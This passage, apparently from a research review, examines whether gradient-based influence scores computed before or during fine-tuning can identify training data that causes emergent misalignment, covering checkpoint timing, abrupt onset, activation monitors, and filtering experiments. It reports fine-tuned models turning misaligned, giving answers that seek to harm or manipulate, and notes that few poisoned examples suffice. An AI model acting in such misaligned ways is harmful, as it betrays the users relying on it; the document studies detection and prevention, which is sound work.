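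The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the beginning clearly, so the researchers trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence between sequences of random tokens that repeated halfway through. The sequences had only the repetition in common, since they shared no tokens. Influence between the repeated halves rose suddenly, while influence between the unrepeated halves stayed low.

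The induction heads began to form just before this rise. This timing supports a link between influence and the new skill, but it also means the influence score gave no advance warning. A direct measurement of the attention heads showed the change slightly sooner.

### Giving the same data more weight at different times

So far the language-model evidence only shows that influence and learning changed together. A later version of the paper adds an intervention. Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps, and in each run they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window. Every run used the same initial weights and data order.

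| Window with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| None | Gradual formation, strongest at about step 9,000 |
| Before the influence score favours it (starting at step 0 or 1,000) | Delayed or unstable formation |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Little change in timing, but the heads stay strong for longer |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Rapid formation during the window |

The Bayesian score, computed on the run without extra weight, matched these results. Extra weight delayed or disrupted learning where the covariance between induction tokens was low, and sped it up where the covariance was rising quickly.

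This is the strongest evidence in the paper that timing matters. It is also a reason for caution about the one-step argument for gradient similarity, because an example's immediate effect can differ in direction from its eventual effect. Putting more weight on induction tokens should lower their loss at the next step, but doing so too early made the model slower to acquire the skill that predicts them best. All the runs shared one initialisation and data order, so the experiment can't show whether the same windows would matter with another seed.

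### What a checkpoint sum loses

TracIn adds up an example's scores over the run, so positive scores early on and negative scores later can cancel. An example that contributes 3, 1, −1 and −3 to a behaviour in four successive stages gets a total of zero, the same as an example that never had any effect. Lee and colleagues object that such methods treat the learning process as a black box.

They also acknowledge that such methods track training more faithfully than a score from a single checkpoint, and can be more accurate. If the help and the harm cancelled in a sum, the sum would be correct for the finished network. The toy network is large enough to fit all eight items exactly, so once training converges, the loss on "sparrow" should be close to zero with or without "dog".

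A developer deciding whether to remove an example from the next run mainly wants to know its total effect, and a sum is the more natural estimate of that. Scores by stage are useful for questions about timing. In the four-stage case, stopping after the second stage would leave the model with 4 units of the behaviour that the rest of the run would have removed. The developer couldn't learn this from a sum over the full run, or learn whether moving the example to a different point in training would help.

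The sum can also misstate the total effect, because immediate effects may not add up. An early push could move the model into a new phase that an equal push in the other direction later fails to reverse. This is a realistic concern because, in the intervention on induction tokens, 500 steps of extra weight affected learning thousands of steps later.

Separate scores still have that problem, because each one leaves out how later training changes the effect. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) estimates, as Deng and colleagues do, how leaving an example out of one particular step changes the final model. The paper reports that data from the early and late stages of training affected the final model most.

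For screening, changes of sign are more worrying than cancellation. The score on the starting model is only the score for the first stage. In the toy network, an early score would have marked "dog" as helpful to "sparrow" and missed the later harm. More precise gradients at the start wouldn't fix this, because the score would be correct for that stage.

Scoring each stage separately also gives a developer several rankings and no rule for choosing among them. The obvious choice is the ranking from the stage when the behaviour appears, but to find that stage the developer needs a training run and a way to detect the behaviour.

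### From the idealised learner to a fine-tuning run

The two-phase argument is about a Bayesian learner, which spreads its probability over many possible weights. Gradient descent has one set of weights at a time, so a real model is never half in one phase and half in the other. Lee and colleagues call the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent the main theoretical gap in their work. The probabilities could be interpreted as shares of runs with different random seeds. If half the runs had become misaligned by a certain step, a small change in the data might cause many of the others to become misaligned too. Lee and colleagues did not test this interpretation in their experiments.

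The sign of a score may also depend on how far the sampler moves from the checkpoint. For a picture of a lemon, Kreer and colleagues found that pictures of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian score but harmful according to EK-FAC. They suspect that the Bayesian score reflected what fruits have in common and EK-FAC reflected the differences between lemons and oranges. If so, a change of sign between two checkpoints could partly reflect a change in what the sampler detects, even with the same settings. In Pythia, at least, the overall pattern varied little across the few settings that Lee and Smith's team tried.

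None of these experiments involved emergent misalignment. The models were tiny and trained from scratch, and the targets were losses on individual items or tokens instead of free-form answers. An instruction-tuned model has already learned its broad categories, so a short fine-tuning run might take it through one transition or none. Its influence scores might then change much less than those of a model trained from scratch.

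A retraining test could show whether timing matters there. Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice data would suit it, since their method already identifies a highly influential fifth of the examples. An experimenter could place that fifth at the beginning, middle or end of otherwise identical runs and compare the misalignment rates. The learning rate would have to stay constant. In the original set-up it falls to zero, so examples near the end would have little effect whatever they contained.

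## Whether emergent misalignment begins abruptly

Researchers who call emergent misalignment a phase transition may mean one or more of three things: that the rate of misaligned answers jumps within a short stretch of training, that the weights sharply change the direction in which they are moving, and that these two changes happen at the same time. Either change could happen without the other. The theory that influence peaks or changes sign at a transition applies here only if fine-tuning passes through one.

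The idea that emergent misalignment begins abruptly owes much to a 2025 paper by Turner and colleagues, who built "model organisms" of emergent misalignment, small set-ups that reproduce it under controlled conditions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) credit them with finding a minimal rank-1 direction for misalignment and a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. A rank-1 LoRA adapter reduces $B$ and $A$ to one vector each, so its path through training is easy to follow. Rao and colleagues report that Turner's team saw the gradient size peak and the adapter's path turn as misalignment rose.

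### Measuring a turn

Let $v_t$ be one of the adapter's two vectors after $t$ steps. The measure of turning, which Rao and colleagues took over from Turner's team, is

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t+5} - v_t, \; v_{t-5} - v_t\big)$$

The first difference points from the current weights to the weights five steps later, and the second points from the current weights to the weights five steps earlier. On a straight path they point in opposite directions, so $c_t$ is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a full reversal gives +1. Rao and colleagues leave out points where the differences are shorter than 0.0035, because the direction of a tiny movement is mostly noise.

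This measure detects only local turns. A 90° turn at a single checkpoint raises $c_t$ to 0 there, but the same turn spread evenly over 100 steps bends the path by only 4.5° every five steps and leaves $c_t$ at about −0.997, close to the −1 of a straight path. The measure also does not depend on speed, so $c_t$ would still be −1 if the weights suddenly moved ten times faster in the same direction. A path of small, unrelated random steps would keep $c_t$ around 0 without any transition.

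### What *An Emergent Mirage* did and did not reproduce

Rao and colleagues used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases of about 700 steps, alternating between risky and safe answers, and tried starting with each kind. They did this with a rank-1 adapter and again with a rank-32 adapter on all the target layers. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and they counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50.

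The risky advice did cause misalignment, and $c_t$ spiked near step 200 in the first risky phase of the rank-1 run. The spike didn't recur in later phases. $c_t$ rose and fell repeatedly, with larger swings in later phases, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The only clear peak in gradient norms within a phase was near step 200, and the researchers call it spurious.

The lack of a spike in the second risky phase is fairly weak evidence against a real transition. An adapter that has already learned to give risky advice might not have to learn that direction again, so the transition could happen only once. Rerunning the first phase with several seeds would be a better test.

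Rao and colleagues also found no correlation between the spike and the misalignment rate. However, going by their captions, the spike comes from the rank-1 run and the misalignment rates from the rank-32 run. They also say they tested behaviour at every 25th checkpoint. Taken literally, that means every 125 steps, which would be too coarse to show whether a jump happened near step 200, although they report some results from as early as step 5 of a phase. Their results therefore neither confirm nor rule out that the turn and the jump coincide.

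In their realignment experiment, 40 safe examples at first seemed to realign the misaligned model, which then stayed aligned even when it was trained on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the realigned model again and, according to their abstract, the rapid realignment itself largely disappeared. A sudden onset of misalignment could also depend on a surface feature of the data such as answer length.

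The study covers one model and mostly one dataset, though Rao and colleagues mention similar trends with bad medical advice. Its results show that the turn isn't a dependable sign of misalignment in general, but it could still be one for other models or datasets.

### How quickly the behaviour appears

Studies that test behaviour at many checkpoints give better evidence about the jump. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints every few steps over a run of about 40 steps, each with 128 examples. The gap in alignment between DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. By step 8, the model trained on insecure code had already learned at least 93% of the coding task.

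*Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and maths data with different amounts of misaligned content, and tested it every two steps. A judge scored its answers for "evil", meaning an active wish to harm or manipulate, and for hallucination, meaning made-up facts. On medical data, the evil score began to rise at steps 14–16. By step 20 it had reached 31 out of 100 with mildly misaligned data and 47 with strongly misaligned data.

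| Study | Training data | When misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Insecure code | After step 8 at the earliest and step 36 at the latest, in the runs that became misaligned |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Reckless medical advice | After steps 1–4 in 11 of 12 models; the other had no safe checkpoint |
| Park and colleagues | Misaligned medical data | Steps 14–16 |
| Park and colleagues | Misaligned maths data | Steps 160–186, but the evil score stayed close to zero |

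The two studies used different batch sizes and learning rates, so their step numbers aren't comparable. Within each study, though, the type of data makes a large difference. Medical advice is close in topic to the alignment questions, so a model may need to generalise less before its answers change.

The timing also depends on the seed. When Qwen3-235B was trained on insecure code, its last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another. With the second seed, the model's truthfulness did not fall until step 36, long after its alignment had begun to fall. The order was reversed in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, where truthfulness fell at about step 3 and alignment only after step 36. If a single switch to a malicious character were responsible, truthfulness and alignment should have changed at about the same time.

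Park and colleagues also found that different behaviours emerged at different times. In the medical runs, hallucination rose from step 2, well before evil. They report that it led by 18–22 checkpoints, or 36–44 steps, which is hard to reconcile with an evil score that starts rising by step 16. *Emergent Misalignment* concludes in its abstract that misalignment "evolves gradually with detectable precursor signals". Yet a rise to 47 within about six steps, in a run of several hundred, is abrupt by most standards. Both descriptions can be right if an earlier change leads to a fast one.

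The best evidence for gradual change comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Phi-4 on several narrow datasets and compared training loss with the judge's average scores. In most cases misalignment grew logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation. They also tried different learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice to see whether a model could learn the data equally well but stay better aligned, and found no substantial difference.

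Misalignment can change smoothly with loss and still change abruptly over training time. In some of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. If misalignment follows the loss, it will also rise quickly in such a run, even without a separate transition.

### How a cutoff can make gradual change look sudden

Most studies report the share of answers that score below a cutoff, and this share can jump even when the answers get worse at a steady pace. In an invented example, a judge's scores for a model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the average falls by 10 points at each checkpoint, and the cutoff is the usual 30.

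| Average score | Answers below 30 (%) |
|---|---|
| 90 | less than 0.01 |
| 80 | 0.04 |
| 70 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 9.1 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 30 | 50 |

The first three drops in the average barely change the misalignment rate, and the next three raise it from about 2% to 50%. Someone who saw only the second column would probably think the model had changed abruptly around the fifth checkpoint.

But real scores may not follow a bell curve. If nearly every answer is either fine, scoring about 90, or malicious, scoring about 10, then the average is 90 minus 80 times the misaligned share, so a sudden rise in the share is an equally sudden fall in the average. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the same 7 of 23 training runs counted as misaligned under both ways of scoring. This supports using either one to decide whether a model ended up misaligned, but they didn't compare the timing of onset.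 Park and colleagues' evil score is an average and still rose within a few steps, so cutoffs can't explain every sudden onset.

Statistical significance is another cutoff. Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the insecure and secure versions don't differ at $p < 0.05$, and they take the latest safe checkpoint as the end of the safe period. With four times as many answers, the same test could detect a gap about half as large, so the measured onset would tend to be earlier. Using the latest safe checkpoint tends to make it later, because a single non-significant result by chance late in the run is enough to extend the safe period.

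Small sets of questions add noise that can look like a jump. When Zhang and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules on 24 questions, some runs scored 16–17 points better than others despite a lower training loss. With more than 200 questions, the largest such difference was 2–5 points. They had sampled each of the 24 questions 100 times, so more answers to the same questions wouldn't have solved the problem. Rao and colleagues used only eight questions, so the ups and downs in their misalignment rates should be interpreted with some caution.

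A smooth curve can also look sudden without any cutoff. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse benign fine-tuning that gradually damages safety. They assume that the first training steps don't move the weights in the directions that matter for safety, but that the curvature of the training loss bends the path towards them. With a constant acceleration $\gamma$, the weights have moved $\frac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$ in a sensitive direction by time $t$. If the harm is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda$ times the square of that distance, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the safety loss, it comes to

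$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda \gamma^2 t^4$$

Halfway through such a stretch of training, only 6% of the eventual harm has occurred, and 68% of it comes in the last quarter, though the curve is smooth throughout. The theory covers early training on harmless data and assumes a starting model that is already optimal for safety, so it shows what a smooth process could look like but doesn't measure emergent misalignment.

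### Whether the model changes before its answers do

Misalignment may build up inside a model before it shows in the model's behavior. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked internal changes in four models with 7–9 billion parameters. They used seven directions in the starting model's activations that represent traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and measured every ten training steps how far the model had shifted along each. A monitor they fitted on four datasets predicted the misalignment rate on three others.

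In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous (a misalignment rate above 6%), the monitor raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where the rate passed 6%. This count includes alarms at that same checkpoint, so it doesn't show that the internal change usually came first.

The size of the internal change did not reliably predict misalignment by itself. Two Llama runs had shifted equally far along the main axis, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. In Llama and Gemma, harmless maths data and bad medical advice shifted the model in almost the same direction, but the medical advice shifted it further. Misalignment in those models therefore seems to have depended more on how far training moved the model than on a change in direction, though this evidence comes from activations at the end of training, not from the path of the weights. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all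 the weights instead of an adapter, the shift levelled off within ten steps and no longer tracked how far misalignment had developed.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested for hidden change more directly. They gave models from the last safe checkpoint system prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave 43–48% misaligned answers, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the version trained on secure code. Most of the change in Qwen had therefore taken place before ordinary questions could reveal it. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed less hidden change under the "evil" prompt. Its early-stopped version gave 45% misaligned answers, closer to the secure version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%.

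### What an abrupt start would mean for early scores

Whether misalignment begins abruptly or gradually does not determine whether scores from the starting model work. They work if they rank the examples correctly, and the correct ranking can stay the same through an abrupt onset or change during a gradual one.

Suppose example E has a gradient similarity of 0.3 with the target set at the start, and example F has 0.1. If both scores suddenly grow tenfold, to 3 and 1, the behaviour will increase sharply. E will still rank first, because the transition only amplified a difference already present in the starting gradients. An abrupt change reorders examples when it affects them unequally, as in the earlier constructed case where A sped up and B didn't.

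Now suppose that the target gradient turns steadily, by 1° every five steps, and the weight path turns with it. At the start, the gradient of E is 20° to one side of the target gradient and that of F is 40° to the other, so their cosines with it are 0.94 and 0.77. If the target gradient turns towards that of F while the gradients of E and F stay fixed, their cosines are equal after 50 steps. After 200 steps, F has a cosine of 1 and E has 0.5. The local measure $c_t$ stays at −0.9998 throughout, so a researcher looking for sharp turns would find none, even though the ranking has reversed.

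Springer and colleagues' theory describes a drift of this kind, in which gradients start at right angles to the safety directions but don't stay there. An experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also suggests that drift matters. Fine-tuning on 100 random benign examples raised attack success on harmful requests to 83.0% in one condition. Choosing the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety lowered this to 54.2%, but didn't bring it below 52% in any condition. Gradient conflict affected how much safety the model lost, but ordinary drift was enough to cause a large loss without it. Both works are about harmless data weakening refusals. For emergent misalignment, whether the training curve is smooth or sharp doesn't establish whether early rankings hold. Finding out requires comparing the examples' gradients at the start with their effects later on.

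## Whether gradients before fine-tuning reveal the data behind misalignment

The most direct evidence comes from Reddy and colleagues, who scored the same code examples against the same harmful answers twice, once with an instruction-tuned model's weights and once with its weights after fine-tuning on insecure code. Only the weights changed, so any difference in the scores comes from the fine-tuning.

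They did this for two models. The finished Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is the checkpoint that Betley and colleagues released, and the finished Mistral-Small-24B comes from another researcher's reproduction of the same training. The code examples were the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure ones from the original experiment. Each example's score was its average gradient similarity to all the verified harmful answers, computed with SimpleLoRIF on the last four transformer blocks.

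### AUC before and after insecure-code training

Reddy and colleagues also swapped the harmful answers between the two models, to see whether the signal depends on who wrote them.

| Weights | Harmful answers from | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

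They conclude that the link between insecure code and harmful answers "does not emerge until after the model has undergone emergent misalignment".

Mistral fits this conclusion much better than Qwen does. With 6,000 examples on each side, an AUC at chance has a standard error of about 0.005, so Qwen's starting value of 0.552 is unlikely to result from which code examples happened to be in the set. It is 0.052 above chance, and fine-tuning added another 0.052, so half of Qwen's final signal was there from the start. By the same calculation, Mistral's starting value of 0.431 is a real reversal, meaning that before fine-tuning, secure code tended to look more like a cause of the harmful answers than insecure code did.

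That standard error doesn't include variation from the choice of harmful answers. Reddy and colleagues say only that this target set is small, and a different set could change all of these numbers.

Untuned Qwen coding models of other sizes also showed a weak signal. The AUC was 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.549 at 3 billion, 0.573 at 7 billion and 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. The untuned 14-billion model came close to the 0.604 of the 32-billion model at the end of fine-tuning. The reason for the drop at 32 billion is unclear, but the scores may have covered less of that model, since four blocks are usually a smaller share of a larger network.

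The finished Mistral did almost as well with Qwen's answers as with its own. But the finished Qwen fell from 0.604 to 0.247 with Mistral's answers, so secure code outscored insecure code about three times out of four. For Qwen, changing the target text affected the score far more than fine-tuning did.

One possible reason is that the score subtracts nothing for aligned answers, so it may pick up features such as length or tone that differ between Qwen's answers and Mistral's. He et al.'s score picked the wrong examples when it lacked this contrast with aligned answers, and the same flaw could explain Mistral's 0.431. A target that includes the contrast might therefore do better on the starting model than these results suggest.

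### Training-set membership

The finished models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, so a score that only detected which examples a model had trained on would also produce a high AUC.

The classical influence function's assumption of a minimum shows how this could happen. At a minimum, the gradients of the $n$ training examples sum to zero, so their average dot product with any target gradient is zero too:

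$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L_T(\hat\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_i) = \nabla L_T(\hat\theta) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_i) = 0$$

At a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, the gradients of the insecure examples average to zero, and so do their scores. The secure examples' scores need not average to zero, because the model never trained on them. After insecure-code training, a step on secure code would probably undo some of the fine-tuning and make the harmful answers less likely, which gives secure code a negative score. Insecure code would then score higher in most comparisons, even with an average score of zero. A short fine-tuning run stops before it reaches a minimum, and normalising the gradients means the average is no longer exactly zero, but the insecure scores could still be close to zero on average.

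The AUC can't distinguish this from the case where insecure code has a positive score and secure code is neutral. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.865 means their averages are about 1.56 standard deviations apart, but it doesn't show where zero lies relative to them. The average score of each group would show whether insecure code still pushes towards the harmful answers or secure code pushes away from them.

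But membership in the training data can't be the whole explanation. When the finished Qwen scored the code against Mistral's answers, the ordering reversed, even though the weights and the code hadn't changed. A score that only detected training data would have ranked insecure code first with either set of answers.

A finished model's gradients can also identify bad data without help from membership, when the model has trained on all the examples being compared. The influence scores of Paulo and colleagues separated good advice from bad even though the model had trained on both. When Kowal and colleagues trained a model on their mixture of secure and insecure code, its evil score was only about 1 out of 100. Training on a subset chosen by influence raised the score roughly tenfold. Neither team tried the starting model's gradients for comparison.

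An easy control would be to repeat the before-and-after comparison on a model trained on the educational set, which has the same insecure answers but causes almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. If that model's AUC rose as much as Mistral's, the score would mostly be detecting familiarity with insecure code. If it stayed near its starting value, that would support Reddy and colleagues' conclusion.

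Reddy and colleagues also did not retrain a model using their insecure-code rankings, so even without the membership problem, the AUC can't show which examples cause the misalignment.

### The first update on insecure code

A more direct look at the start of training comes from Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, an independent study of a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It measures whether the very first update on insecure code already favours misaligned answers. For each question $q_i$, Nadaf paired a misaligned answer $a_i^{+}$ with an aligned answer $a_i^{-}$ of similar length and defined a margin:

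$$M_i(\theta) = \log p_\theta(a_i^{+} \mid q_i) - \log p_\theta(a_i^{-} \mid q_i)$$

Unlike the target in the before-and-after comparison, this margin has a contrast built in. Adam's first update moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For a dataset $D$, the score is therefore

$$R_i(D) = \nabla M_i(\theta_0) \cdot \big(-\text{sign}\, \nabla L_D(\theta_0)\big)$$

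where $L_D$ is the loss on the dataset. A positive score means that the first update makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

Insecure code scored higher than the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of questions. This is evidence against the idea that the link appears only after misalignment, but the average difference was small, about 7% of the score that both datasets shared.

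The kind of text affected the score more than its intent did. In cosine form, the score was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat, and 0.0316 for a control that kept the insecure code but broke its connection to the prompts. A developer ranking a mixed dataset by this score would flag harmless chat ahead of insecure code.

Nadaf then trained on each dataset and measured the margins again at six checkpoints, up to step 375. The first-update scores correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80. This correlation is across groups of questions, so it shows that early gradients predict which questions' margins will move. Nadaf attributes most of it to some margins moving easily whatever the training data. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards,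 but neither result ranks training examples.

The small difference between the datasets did not carry over to behaviour either. After training, the insecure-code models gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the educational ones 4.5–8.0%, the reverse of the usual order. Because this set-up did not reproduce the original effect, it is a poor test of whether early gradients can predict it.

The starting gradient may point the wrong way, judging by three other models that did become misaligned, after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Nadaf compared their total weight changes with the margin's gradient on the starting model. The agreement was five to seven times weaker than for the first update on insecure code, and weaker than for harmless chat. The training data differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the result would make sense if the path to misalignment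 turns away from its initial direction.

The starting model can nevertheless represent the misaligned character. Nadaf found a small set of directions in its activations that separates a reckless speaker from a careful one. Adding these directions to the activations, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of the model's answers misaligned. The starting model seems to lack a strong gradient link from insecure code to that character.

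The directions came from layers 18, 24 and 30 of the model's 48, well below the last four blocks, where Reddy and colleagues computed their gradients. Those gradients still depend on information from the middle layers, but they leave out how the middle layers' own weights would change. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing on maths questions, so an early signal for misalignment could exist elsewhere in the network. Repeating the comparison with all the blocks would settle this fairly easily.

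*Re-Emergent Misalignment* found a clearer separation between gradients from insecure and educational examples in the untuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the starting model Reddy and colleagues used. It compared gradients in the final attention layer's output weights. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed.

The opposition between the two groups may be exaggerated, because the study subtracted the mean gradient before comparing them. If that mean covers two groups of equal size, subtracting it makes the group averages point in exactly opposite directions, even if they originally differed only slightly. The separation may be real, but the study did not compare either group with the gradient of harmful answers, so the separation alone does not show that the starting model's gradients can identify which dataset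 will cause harm.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

No published study appears to have retrained models on emergent-misalignment data to compare gradient scores from the starting model, scores from the final model and scores summed over checkpoints. Kowal and colleagues list a systematic comparison between base and fine-tuned models as future work.

They did complete a related comparison between scores based on the starting model's activations and gradient scores from the finished model, and checked both by retraining. The activation scores did well when the training data was close to the evil behaviour, as with medical advice and extreme opinions. On faulty maths, the simplest of them sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. But the comparison changed both the model's state and the type of score, so it can't show which one mattered. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026)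 also makes predictions before fine-tuning, but it predicts whether a whole dataset will cause misalignment, not which examples are responsible.

A decisive experiment needs data that reliably causes misalignment, or retraining will have no misalignment to change. Insecure code is a poor choice for small models, since it caused no misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B in Kowal and colleagues' tests. Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice data would work better, with OLMo 3 7B as the model.

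The experimenter could train on both kinds of example, 5,000 bad and 5,000 good, and hold out another 1,000 of each. If the scores separate the held-out examples as well as the trained ones, the separation isn't just due to the model having seen the examples. Paulo and colleagues held out 100 bad examples. With 100 of each kind, the standard error of an AUC near chance is about 0.04, nearly as large as Qwen's gain from fine-tuning, compared with about 0.013 with 1,000 of each.

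One pass in batches of 16 takes 625 updates. Saving a checkpoint every ten updates would give 62 checkpoints plus the starting model. At each one, the experimenter would use gradients to score every example against the same target set, which should contrast misaligned answers with aligned ones. The gradients should cover the full weight matrices in all the blocks, because a fresh LoRA adapter leaves out part of the starting gradient. The starting score, the final score and the sum across checkpoints would then differ only in the model weights used to compute them.

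Work on pretraining is a rough guide to how often to save checkpoints. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores examples in Pythia-1.4B relative to a reference checkpoint. Moving the reference from the last step (143,000) to step 140,000 barely changed the rankings (rank correlation 0.997), but much earlier references gave markedly different ones. Fine-tuning may behave differently, so the experimenter should also check whether dropping every second checkpoint from the sum changes the ranking.

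The saved checkpoints would show when the signal appears, which Reddy and colleagues could not see because they scored only the start and end of the run. The timing could also help with the membership problem, but that would require training a larger model on insecure code. In Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned most of the coding task before its alignment fell. If the AUC rises while the model is learning to write insecure code, the score probably reflects familiarity with the data. The conclusion of Reddy and colleagues would look much stronger if the AUC rose only when the misaligned answers appeared.

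Retraining is the main test. The experimenter should rank only the bad examples, so that a score cannot succeed just by separating them from the good ones, and then retrain without the top or bottom 20% by each score. Three scores with two cuts each, plus a random cut, make seven conditions. At twelve runs per condition, as Paulo and colleagues used, the test takes 84 short runs. The runs should use new seeds, and the test questions should differ from those used to build the target set.

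The measure of success is the gap in misalignment between removing the bottom 20% and removing the top 20%. On career advice alone, finished-model scores gave a gap of almost 15 points. In the new experiment, the final score's gap would be the standard for judging the starting score and the sum. If the starting score's gap came close to it, a developer could rank this kind of data without a training run, even if the early AUC was poor. If the starting score's gap was near zero while the final score's was large, the early gradients would have failed, even if they separated good advice from bad. If the sum's gap was larger than both, the middle of the run would contain information missing from the start and the end.

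A method that works on bad advice might not work on insecure code, where the training data looks much less like the misaligned behaviour. A similar retraining test on code would need a model large enough to become clearly misaligned from it, so the 84 runs would take far more compute.

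## What can be screened before training begins

An AUC does not directly tell a developer how much bad data a filter would remove. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them bad, and the developer discards the 2,000 with the highest scores. Suppose also that good and bad scores follow bell curves with the same spread and with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. The AUC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The cutoff $c$ solves

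$$0.1\,[1-\Phi(c-d)] + 0.9\,[1-\Phi(c)] = 0.2$$

and the filter catches a share $1-\Phi(c-d)$ of the bad examples. The table applies this to the AUCs that Reddy and colleagues measured on insecure code.

| Scoring model | AUC | Bad examples caught (%) | Bad share of the remaining data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after insecure-code training | 0.865 | 69 | 3.8 |
| Qwen, after | 0.604 | 30 | 8.7 |
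| Qwen, before | 0.552 | 25 | 9.4 |
| Random removal | 0.5 | 20 | 10.0 |
| Mistral, before | 0.431 | 14 | 10.7 |

The filter barely improves on discarding examples at random when it uses Qwen's starting weights, and with Mistral's it does worse than random, raising the share of bad data. Removing more data would catch more of the bad examples, but the developer would lose much of the dataset. Catching 90% of them would mean discarding 44% of the dataset at an AUC of 0.865, and 87% at 0.552.

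Even the best of these filters leaves about 310 bad examples. Paulo and colleagues got full misalignment from 295 examples of bad advice, though with no good examples mixed in. Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as datasets grow. That evidence is about deliberate attacks, but if emergent misalignment works the same way, the number of bad examples left matters more than the percentage removed.

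### Gradients on the starting model

Scoring data on the starting model requires no training, but the harmful answers used as the target must come from elsewhere. For SafeTulu, Reddy and colleagues used public unsafe answers and tried no other target set for filtering. A developer can store the training data's compressed gradients and later compare them with new targets, such as sycophantic answers, without processing the data again.

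It is hard to tell by reading the examples whether the gradient filter removes the right ones. In three maths subsets of Tulu 3, an AI judge removed 15.4–15.6% of each, while the gradient filter removed 7.9% of one and 19.4% of another. In the subset where it removed 7.9%, the filter removed examples with Python error messages at 1.71 times the overall rate. It also removed a chat consisting of a user's "hi" and a friendly reply. Reddy and colleagues suspect that direct answers reinforce immediate compliance, but they call these patterns only suggestive. They propose removing only the error-message examples and retraining, to test whether those examples weaken safety.

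### A short warm-up run on a sample

A warm-up run on 5% of the data, as in *LESS*, gives the developer a slightly trained model for scoring the data. The run takes little compute, and it has improved data selection for ordinary capabilities. For emergent misalignment, it may stop too early.

If the gradient link between insecure code and harmful answers forms only as the model becomes misaligned, a warm-up model that is still aligned will rank the data much as the starting model did. The warm-up may improve scores for other behaviours, such as following instructions, so the developer could easily trust the warm-up model too much.

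This seems possible. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, misalignment from insecure code appeared after 8 to 36 steps of 128 examples each, or roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples. Four passes over 5% of a 6,000-example dataset cover only 1,200 examples, counting repeats. A mixed dataset makes the problem worse. If 10% of 10,000 examples are bad, a 5% sample contains about 50 bad ones, and Paulo and colleagues found that one pass over 59 bad examples had little effect even with no good data mixed in.

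The developer can check whether the warm-up run went far enough by asking the warm-up model free-form questions. Misaligned answers would show that it did, and would also provide targets. Aligned answers are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the data is harmless or that the run was too short.

### A full pilot run

The best evidence from retraining is for a full pilot run, which Paulo and colleagues used in their removal experiments. The developer trains on the whole dataset once, scores every example on the resulting model, and then retrains the starting model on the filtered data.

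A pilot on a large post-training mixture could take as much compute as the real run. It also produces a misaligned model, although a model that never leaves a test environment is much less risky than a released one.

### A deliberately misaligned model as the scorer

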